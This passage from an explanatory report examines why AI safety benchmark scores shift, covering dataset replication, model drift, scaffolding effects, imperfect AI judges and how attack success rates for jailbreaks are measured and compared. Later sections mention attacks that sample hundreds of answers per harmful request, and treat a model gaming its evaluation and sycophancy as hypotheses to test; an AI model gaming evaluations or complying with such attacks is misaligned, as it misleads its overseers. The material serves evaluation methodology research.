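Zhang and colleagues deliberately removed some older patients from intensive care data from the Midwest of the United States, trained a model on the remaining data to predict deaths, and applied it in the South. The Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 0.0108 of that (29.5%) to age. When they added older patients and retrained the model, the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%. The method had correctly identified age as a cause, but its attribution did not predict how much adding older patients would help,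 because retraining also changes the model.

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents a later method that first searches for a subgroup whose results have become unacceptably worse, then tests which variables explain the decline. The method would suit a safety test in which results worsen slightly on average but much more for a few kinds of request.

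All these methods assume that the model and the judge stay the same, since a change in either would look like an outcome shift. Crossed reruns should therefore come first. The statistical methods can then help explain any part of the change that comes from the requests or their circumstances.

### A new test for ImageNet

Researchers have tried to explain why image classifiers scored lower on a new test for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that developers had used for about a decade. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built the new test of 10,000 photographs by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Every classifier's score fell, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points, and the best classifier's score fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

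They split the difference into three gaps. Each test is a sample from a larger population of photographs, so

old test error − new test error = (old test error − old population error) + (old population error − new population error) + (new population error − new test error).

The first term is the *adaptivity gap*, which arises because developers have tuned their models on the old test. The second is the *distribution gap* between the two populations, and the third is the *generalisation gap*, which is sampling noise in the new test. These correspond to three of the drivers: the optimisation effect, distribution shift and sampling noise. Proxy error has no term of its own, so a difference in label quality would be counted in one of these three.

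The equation is always true because the population errors cancel out, but nobody can observe those errors directly. Sampling noise is easy to estimate. With 10,000 photographs, it would rarely move the accuracy by more than a point, so it can't explain a drop of 11 points. For a single model, however, there is no clear way to separate the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap.

Recht and colleagues therefore compared many models. If tuning on the old test had inflated its scores, one would expect the later models, which had the most opportunity for such tuning, to lose the most on the new test. Instead, the results closely followed the line

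new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

A model that scored 60% on the old test would score about 46% on the new one, a loss of nearly 14 points, while a model that scored 80% would score about 69%, a loss of 11. The smaller loss for the higher-scoring model is good evidence against adaptivity that grows with each generation of models. Recht and colleagues point out that it doesn't rule out adaptivity that affects all models equally.

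That left the distribution gap as the leading explanation, and a further experiment showed how easily it could arise. At least ten paid workers had looked at each candidate photograph and said whether it matched its label. The *selection frequency* is the share who said yes. The researchers built three versions of the new test from the same pool of photographs:

| How they chose the photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the old test |
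|---|---|---|
| To match the old test's frequencies | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The highest available | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three versions had correct labels, but a reader who saw only one could have concluded that the classifiers had got much worse, slightly worse or slightly better, depending on which one it was.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) showed that the matching used for the first version was biased, because about ten workers give only a noisy measurement of how recognisable a photograph is. That version had seemed the fairest comparison, since the old test's average frequency was 71%.

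An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose that 90% of people would accept a clear photograph and 50% would accept an unclear one. The old test contains 80% clear photographs, and the new pool contains 30%. The researchers find photographs in both that exactly 7 of 10 workers accepted. In the old test, about two thirds of these are clear photographs that happened to be accepted by fewer workers than expected, so on average 76% of people would accept them. In the new pool, most are unclear photographs that happened to be accepted by more workers than expected, and the average is 57%. The new photographs are therefore harder, even though their measured frequencies match those of the old ones.

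After correcting for this bias, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. The new photographs were harder, as Recht and colleagues had said, but much of the difference came from their attempt to make the two tests equal. Developers who replace an old safety test could make the same mistake if they match new requests to old ones using only a few trial answers to each.

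### Did GPT-4 get worse?

In a 2023 dispute over ChatGPT, the test stayed the same and the model changed, the reverse of the ImageNet case. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on identical questions. On one task, saying whether a number was prime, reported accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%.

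Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, replied that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. When they tried composite numbers, they found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". Neither was really working out the answer. For two models that always give one of these answers, the measured change depends entirely on the mix of numbers:

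| Share of primes in the test | Always answers "prime" | Always answers "composite" | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | −100 points |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | +100 points |

Using the same questions for both versions showed that the model's behaviour had changed, but not that it had lost an ability, because a test whose questions all have the same correct answer can't distinguish ability from a habit of giving that answer. Safety tests that contain only harmful requests have the same weakness.

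Chen and colleagues later revised their paper to include composite numbers. On the revised test, accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. A model that always gives the same answer would be expected to score about 51%, but 84% is too high for such a model, so the revised result doesn't fully fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account. Chen and colleagues partly attributed the drop to the June version being less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. That is also a change in behaviour, though a user who relied on the instruction would still have got worse answers.

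The paper also reported that the share of GPT-4's programs that would run without editing had fallen from 52% to 10%. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, and the test counted those as part of the program. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the test hadn't checked whether the code was correct. In the crossed table's terms, this was an interaction between a new model and an old scoring rule. The rule had worked well enough for the March version's style, but a rule that ignored the marks would have measured a different change.

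### An agent scaffold that lost the answer options

A *scaffold* is software around a model that decides what the model sees and how many times to call it. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether scaffolds affect safety scores by running six models on four benchmarks, both directly and with three scaffolds, for a total of 60,112 scored answers. The benchmarks covered social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy and unnecessary refusals. Two of the scaffolds changed the average share of safe answers by less than one percentage point. The third, map-reduce, lowered it from 75.9% to 68.6%, a drop of 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1).

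Map-reduce first asks the model to split a task into smaller questions. Separate calls to the model, known as workers, answer these, and a final call combines their answers. Most of the benchmark questions were multiple-choice, but Gringras found that the answer options rarely reached the workers. In a sample of 150 tasks, signs of the options appeared in 75 of the original inputs but in only 8 of the 423 worker calls. The final call still received the full question and had to choose an option using the workers' answers, which were usually produced without the options.

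Gringras then gave the options back to the workers and reran 200 questions on bias and misconceptions with five of the models. These are the numbers of safe answers out of 200:

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
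| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Across the five models, map-reduce lost 173 safe answers, and restoring the options recovered 103 of them, or about 60%. The missing options therefore probably explain much of the drop on these two benchmarks, but the estimates for individual models are imprecise. For GPT-5.2, the 95% interval for the share recovered runs from 4% to 67%. The rerun also told the workers to consider the options, so it changed their instructions as well as their information. Gringras concludes that the experiments can't show how much of the effect is due to format and how much to reasoning.

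Removing answer options does not always make models less safe. In a separate experiment with 220 questions, Gringras compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same items, without splitting the task. The share of safe answers was higher without options, at 99.2% against 94.3% for bias and 85.0% against 79.3% for misconceptions. A language model judged the open-ended answers while a program checked the multiple-choice ones, so part of the difference may come from the scoring. Still, removing the options seems to reduce safety mainly when a later step has to choose among them. As with the new judge in the running example, the effect depends on the rest of the setup.

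Longer reasoning alone doesn't explain the drop under map-reduce. Asking models to reason at length about the intact question changed their accuracy by −0.4 to +5.5 points, while map-reduce lowered it by 5.5 to 30 points on the same items. The wording of a scaffold's instructions can matter a lot, however. When Gringras kept the number of calls constant but told the models to review their answers aggressively for bias, accuracy on the bias benchmark fell for all six models, by 2.3 to 22 points. Models tended to switch to "cannot be determined" even when the passage contained the answer. It is unknown whether something similar happened inside map-reduce.

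The average of 7.3 points also combines changes in opposite directions. Map-reduce lowered the score for misconceptions by 19.3 points but improved the one for unnecessary refusals. On sycophancy, the average rose by only 0.4 points because Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8. The two had started at opposite ends of the range, with 49% and 11% of their answers free of sycophancy, and both ended near 30%. The scaffold may have removed much of what made them respond differently.

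An earlier forum post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), came to the simpler conclusion that the "scaffold finding was actually a format finding". One argument was that scaffolding had almost no effect when the question format was held constant. The later paper explains that this comparison used a scaffold other than map-reduce, in which every worker saw the whole question, so it can't show what effect map-reduce would have with the format held constant.

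The post also reported a much larger effect of format on the bias benchmark than the paper did, 16.2 points instead of 4.8. The open-ended score was 99.2% in both versions, while the multiple-choice score rose from 83.0% in the post to 94.3% in the paper. Gringras built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the tested models, and recommends that an independent team repeat the study with software built using a different model. Without Opus in the data, the drop from map-reduce is 5.6 points.

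## What a decomposition can show about size and direction

Rerunning a test with old and new versions shows how the score responds to each change. It doesn't show whether the old or new judge was more accurate, so a developer who has only the scores can't tell whether the later model does more harm. Statisticians call a quantity *identified* if the available data and stated assumptions allow only one value for it. The size of a real change in safety is often not identified, and sometimes neither is its direction.

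### Why scores alone are not enough

The argument rests on three premises:

- Nobody observes the target, such as the true rate of harm in real use.
- The score depends on both the target and the error in measuring it.
- Nothing else the evaluator knows limits that error.

If each score is the target plus an error, then in the running example

7% − 4% = change in target + change in error.

This is one equation with two unknowns. The target could have risen by 3 points with the error unchanged, or fallen by 1 point while the error grew by 4. Splitting the error among more drivers only adds unknowns. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban propose a framework for such a decomposition, which relates the gap between proxy and target to optimisation pressure, proxy error, noise, the amount of evidence, distribution shift and the training process. They accept that it has the same limit, and offer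 it as a checklist for designing studies rather than an equation to solve.

Whether the first premise holds depends on what is being estimated. A company's policy team can measure how often it would object to the answers to these 200 requests by reading all 200 answers. Harm in real use is much harder to observe, and a rate may not be the right measure of it. Suppose that one severely harmful answer does as much damage as ten mildly harmful ones. Replacing a model that gives 3% mild and 1% severe answers with one that gives 7% mild and no severe answers would then raise the rate of harmful answers from 4% to 7% but reduce the damage from 13 (3 + 10) to 7. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels.

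The second premise is weakest when a program can check the outcome. For example, a test that counts unauthorised payments from a simulated bank account has almost no judging error, though its tasks may still differ from real ones.

People who want to avoid the conclusion usually challenge the third premise, for example by adding more judges. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that more judges are not enough. Suppose each pattern of verdicts is as common among harmful answers as among harmless ones. The evaluator would then see the same verdicts whether the true rate of harmful answers was 0% or 100%. Adding judges doesn't rule this case out. Assuming that harmful answers get at least as many flags as harmless ones doesn't rule it out either, because the numbers could be equal.

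A stronger assumption makes it possible to find the true rate without human labels. If three judges all do better than guessing and their mistakes are independent of one another, their pattern of agreement determines the rate. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) tested this classical result in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* by simulating judges that shared some of their errors. The method gave an estimate of 50.2% when the true rate was 52.5%. When they allowed for all the dependence they had built into the simulation, the single estimate became a range from 41.3% to 59.7%. In a real evaluation, nobody would know how much dependence to allow for, because it can't be determined from the judges' verdicts. Independence is also a strong assumption for language models, because they learn from overlapping data.

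### Measuring the target separately

The impasse ends if the evaluator can measure the target in a way that doesn't share the score's errors. Suppose that each test has 2,000 requests, and the judge flags 80 answers in March and 140 in June. Experts read all the flagged answers and a random tenth of the others. In March they find 60 harmful answers among the flagged ones and 1 among the 192 unflagged ones they read. In June they find 78 and 2 (of 186). Each harmful answer in the unflagged sample represents ten, so the estimates are

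March: (60 + 1 × 10)/2,000 = 3.5%

June: (78 + 2 × 10)/2,000 = 4.9%.

By this estimate, the rate on these requests rose by 1.4 points, and the other 1.6 points of the measured rise came from the judge. The experts read only a tenth of the answers that the judge passed, so the 1.4-point estimate has a standard error of about 0.8 points, and even the direction of the change isn't quite settled. They would have to read more of those answers to settle it.

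Ameur and colleagues recommend random audits of this kind whenever there is a budget for them, because the evaluator controls who reads what and needs no theory of how the judge makes mistakes. The usual alternative is to measure the judge's error rates once and use them to correct every model's score. If those rates are TPR₀ and FPR₀, but the judge's rates on the tested model are TPR and FPR, the corrected score is wrong by

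[*p*(TPR − TPR₀) + (1 − *p*)(FPR − FPR₀)] / (TPR₀ − FPR₀).

In the earlier example, where a true rate of 3% appeared as 6.4%, this gives 0.97 × 0.031/0.887 ≈ 3.4 points.

In a partly simulated benchmark with four agents, corrections based on one set of error rates were wrong by up to 24.5 points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 repetitions, even though the error rates were exact for the data they came from. With random audits, the largest bias was below 0.3 points. The simulation was designed to have this problem, but there is some sign of it in real data. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successful web tasks when the agent's record was short, but only 18% to 48% when it was long. They did not rerun that analysis, and length may not be the cause of the drop.

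Auditing the test's own answers corrects the judge's errors but not those that come from the requests. If the March version was the best-scoring of 13 equally safe checkpoints and got its 4% by luck, experts who read the same answers would confirm the 4%, because most of those answers really were harmless. An external target measure therefore needs new requests as well as a different way of judging the answers. The developer also has to choose the measure in advance, because trying five and reporting the one that agrees with the score would invalidate the check.

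A second language model may be a poor substitute for the experts if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studies these shared errors and describes filters to correct for them that need about 100 trusted labels. Systematic bias in those labels could still distort the result. Experts make mistakes too, so a disagreement between the score and the external measure doesn't prove that the score is wrong. Ulurmak and Kurban therefore ask for repeated measurements of the target, with their own error bars.

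### Bounds from rough knowledge of the judge

Without an external measure, an evaluator may still know roughly how good the judge is. Suppose that its true positive rate lies between 70% and 95% and its false positive rate between 1% and 4%. Putting these limits into the correction formula gives a range for the true rate. The highest value assumes that the judge misses the most harm and raises the fewest false alarms:

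March: (0.04 − 0.01)/(0.70 − 0.01) ≈ 4.3%

June: (0.07 − 0.01)/(0.70 − 0.01) ≈ 8.7%.

The lowest value assumes the reverse:

March: (0.04 − 0.04)/(0.95 − 0.04) = 0%

June: (0.07 − 0.04)/(0.95 − 0.04) ≈ 3.3%.

What this implies for the change depends on whether the judge's error rates stayed the same:

| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| True rate in March | 0% | 4.3% |
| True rate in June | 3.3% | 8.7% |
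| Change, if the error rates may differ | about −1 point | +8.7 points |
| Change, if the error rates are the same | +3.2 points | +4.5 points |

If the judge's error rates may have differed between March and June, the later model could be slightly safer. A lenient judge in March could have scored a true rate of 4.3% as 4%, and a strict one in June could have scored a true rate of 3.3% as 7%. The developer could rule this out by showing that the June judge's false positive rate was below 3%, so it would be worth having the experts check more harmless answers.

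If the judge's error rates are the same in both measurements, the false alarms largely cancel and the true change is 0.03/(TPR − FPR). This change is positive as long as the judge flags harmful answers more often than harmless ones, but its size could be anywhere from 3.2 to 4.5 points.

Sampling noise widens all these ranges. With 200 requests per test, combining the judge's limits with the usual 95% intervals gives a true rate between 0% and 8.3% in March and between 0% and 13.8% in June. The true rate could therefore have risen or fallen between the two tests, even if the judge never changed.

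Bounds are also only as reliable as the limits they assume. *Noisy but Valid* (2026), which develops statistical tests for imperfect judges, notes that a test may exceed its stated false alarm rate if the judge is worse than the assumed limit.

Chen and colleagues used three AI judges to bound the share of 1,000 chatbot responses that were toxic. Experts had labelled 65% of them as toxic. GPT-4 flagged 56.2%, GPT-4 Turbo 48.3% and Claude-2 27.2%, and a majority vote would have flagged 48%. Using cautious lower limits on how well each model recognised toxic and harmless responses, the researchers bounded the true rate between 46.8% and 74.4%. That range contains the experts' figure, but it is 28 points wide, and adding the two weaker judges to GPT-4 did not narrow it. The researchers took the judges' error rates from the same 1,000 responses, so the example illustrates the method more than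 it tests it.

### When attack success rates can be compared

Many safety comparisons use the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets the model to comply. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give two conditions that together make such a comparison meaningful. The two estimands, the quantities the scores are meant to estimate, must be worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and each score must validly measure its estimand.

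One of their examples fails the first condition. A published study reported that its new attack succeeded 89% of the time against the model Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for an older attack. The new attack generated 392 answers per request and counted the one that a scoring model rated highest, while the older attack generated only one. A request with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 attempts, so the two figures measure different things. Larger samples or a better judge would not have made them comparable.

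The researchers also sent Llama 2 7B each of 160 unmodified requests 50 times at a high temperature, and at least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 attack methods in an earlier study had reached 88% with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is inexact, but much of that attack's apparent effectiveness may have come from the number of attempts.

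The second condition can fail even if two tests use the same protocol. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both comply with half of all attacks, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. Yet one model scores 46% and the other 60%. These scores arise if the judge's true and false positive rates are 76% and 16% for the first model, and 90% and 30% for the second:

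0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 46%

0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 60%.

A judge's overall accuracy is therefore not enough to justify a comparison. The researchers recommend reporting error rates separately for each model and each attack. Few studies do this, although the differences can be large. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, had two widely used judges mark 5.3 million answers. The resulting attack success rates differed between the judges by up to 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models.

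The requests can be invalid as well. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests about political activities that the study with 17 attacks had treated as harmful. Complying would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy in one case, while seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable, so a high success rate on those ten is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

### Why the sizes need not add up

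Even a developer who could measure every driver might not be able to divide the change among them. For example, selection and noise together made the best-scoring of 13 equally safe checkpoints score about 3 points too low. Without noise, all 13 would have scored the same, so selecting the best would not have lowered the score. If there had been only one checkpoint, its score would still have been noisy but would not have tended to be too low. Because the 3 points require both drivers, any split between them is a convention, including the 1.5 points that Shapley values would assign to each.

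Sampling settings and scoring rules interact in a similar way, so the size of temperature's effect depends on the scoring rule. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 under 49 settings. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures. The chance of at least one success in 49 answers rose steadily with temperature, because many requests that almost never succeeded at lower temperatures gained a small chance of success. If a request's chance of success per answer rises from 0% to 1%, its expected score rises by 1 percentage point when one answer is scored and by 39 points when any success in 49 answers counts.

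An effect can also change direction as conditions change. In the invented model with three possible answers, mild optimisation raised the average target value and stronger optimisation lowered it again. Two careful experiments could therefore show opposite effects of training, each correct for the range of optimisation tested. To measure such an effect, Ulurmak and Kurban advise varying one defined training step while keeping the base model, data and test as constant as possible. They call the result a local effect, which doesn't establish a general law.

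### Four levels of evidence

Ulurmak and Kurban sort evidence about a driver into four levels. Only interventions and mechanisms, they argue, justify causal language.

| Level | What someone has found | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom | Scores bunch together or change with the wording, or judges disagree | Something may be wrong with the measurement |
| Selection association | The symptom goes with repeated choice among models or checkpoints | Selection is a plausible cause |
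| Intervention | Changing one driver on purpose changed the proxy, the target or both | The driver had this effect in this setting |
| Mechanism | An explanation of how the intervention worked has survived tests against rival explanations | The driver had this effect, for a known reason |

By this standard, a 20-point change in the harmful-response rate when someone rewords the judge's instructions is a symptom of proxy error, but it doesn't show how far either rate is from the truth. The experiments by Gao and colleagues are interventions, because they varied the amount of optimisation and measured both the proxy and a stand-in for the target. The comparison of DeepSeek's V3 and R1-Zero isn't an intervention, because the two models differ in more than the amount of reinforcement learning. Gringras's study of map-reduce comes closer to identifying a mechanism. Restoring the missing answer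 options recovered much of the lost score, as the explanation predicted, though the rerun also changed the instructions.

Published scores rarely get beyond the first two levels. A developer that controls its own training can reach the third, but only if it also measures the target. An experiment that varies the training but records only the safety score can show what changes the score, but not what happened to safety itself.

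### An audit of ten models

To illustrate their framework, Ulurmak and Kurban collected public evidence on ten models, including GPT-5.3, Claude Opus 4.5 and Llama 4. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on seven measures: capability, resistance to one attack attempt, resistance to 100 attempts, sycophancy, privacy, transparency and auditability. Capability scores range only from 0.86 to 0.92, while scores for resistance to 100 attempts range from 0.15 to 0.52. These ranges alone are not enough to conclude that the models are equally capable but very different in safety.

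The data can't support that conclusion. The scores come from tests with different prompts, judges and numbers of attempts, so some of the spread in resistance may reflect the tests. Also, 13 of the 70 scores are estimates, and a second table, which lists where the evidence came from, marks 27 entries as estimated. For resistance to 100 attempts, the second table lists a directly reported value for only two of the ten models, while the score table marks only one value as an estimate. Ulurmak and Kurban say that the two tables record different things, but the tables differ most in the column that matters most to the comparison.

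The relation between capability and safety is also unclear. The published scores give a correlation of about 0.23 between capability and resistance to 100 attempts, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.5 to 0.75, so more capable models could be considerably safer or considerably less safe. Reliably detecting a true correlation of 0.23 would take about 145 models, all tested under one protocol.

On average, the four models that only their developers can run score 0.11 higher than the six downloadable ones on the behavioural measures, and 0.27 higher on transparency and auditability. Combining the seven scores into a single safety score would make much of this difference in documentation look like a difference in behaviour. Ulurmak and Kurban reach the same conclusion, and they treat the audit as a demonstration of their framework, not a test of it.

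### Whether anything could count against the framework

A sceptic could object that a framework with this many drivers can describe any result, and so cannot predict which one will occur. If score and target rise together, one can say the proxy was good, and if they diverge, one can point to proxy error, too much optimisation or a shift.

Ulurmak and Kurban anticipate this objection. They write that evidence of this flexibility weakens the framework, and they list results that would count against particular uses of it:

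- A claim that a benchmark has lost touch with its target is in trouble if the improvement also appears on unseen questions, under other ways of running the test, on external tasks and in other groups of models.
- A claim of over-optimisation is in trouble if stronger optimisation improves both the proxy and an independent measure of the target, across training seeds and shifts that the researchers chose beforehand.
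- A claim that a model is gaming its evaluation is in trouble if the difference in behaviour disappears once researchers control for misunderstood prompts, ordinary distribution shift and judging errors.

These conditions are strict enough to make the individual claims testable, but not the framework itself. If optimisation improved both proxy and target in one model family, Ulurmak and Kurban would count that against the local hypothesis and keep the framework. The objection therefore holds when someone offers the decomposition as an explanation of why safety scores change. It is much weaker when the decomposition serves as a checklist, which can be useful without predicting anything, as long as the developer names the suspected driver and the result that would rule it out before running the test.

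### When a rough answer is enough

Beyer and colleagues argue that current safety tests are too noisy, but they also give arguments against this view. Small tests are cheap to run and informative when effects are large. With 50 requests per attack, for example, the difference between success rates of 95% and 30% has a standard error of about 7 points, so chance could hardly explain the 65-point gap. They also point out that image generation advanced quickly even though researchers criticised its standard measures, and that better designs for image classifiers have often kept their advantage on new data.

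This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks imperfect tests are worthless, but it applies less well to a developer deciding whether to release a model. The new ImageNet test largely preserved the ranking of the classifiers while lowering all their scores by several points. Researchers comparing two methods mainly need the ranking, but a developer checking a model against a limit on acceptable harm needs the rate itself. A change from 4% to 7% is also much smaller than the effects that 50 requests can reveal.

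A wide range can still be enough to make a decision if every value in it leads to the same choice. Ignoring sampling noise, the June version's true rate is between 3.3% and 8.7% according to the bounds. A developer can release the model if it accepts any rate below 10%, but should not if it accepts at most 3%. If its limit is 5%, it has to narrow the range, or decide that an unsafe release would be so much worse than a delay that it should act as if the true rate were at the upper end.

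A developer can postpone a release because two safety scores got worse, without knowing why. Choosing a remedy takes more evidence, because the developer has to decide whether to retrain the model, replace the judge or rewrite the test. Retraining a model to satisfy a faulty judge could improve the score without making the model safer.
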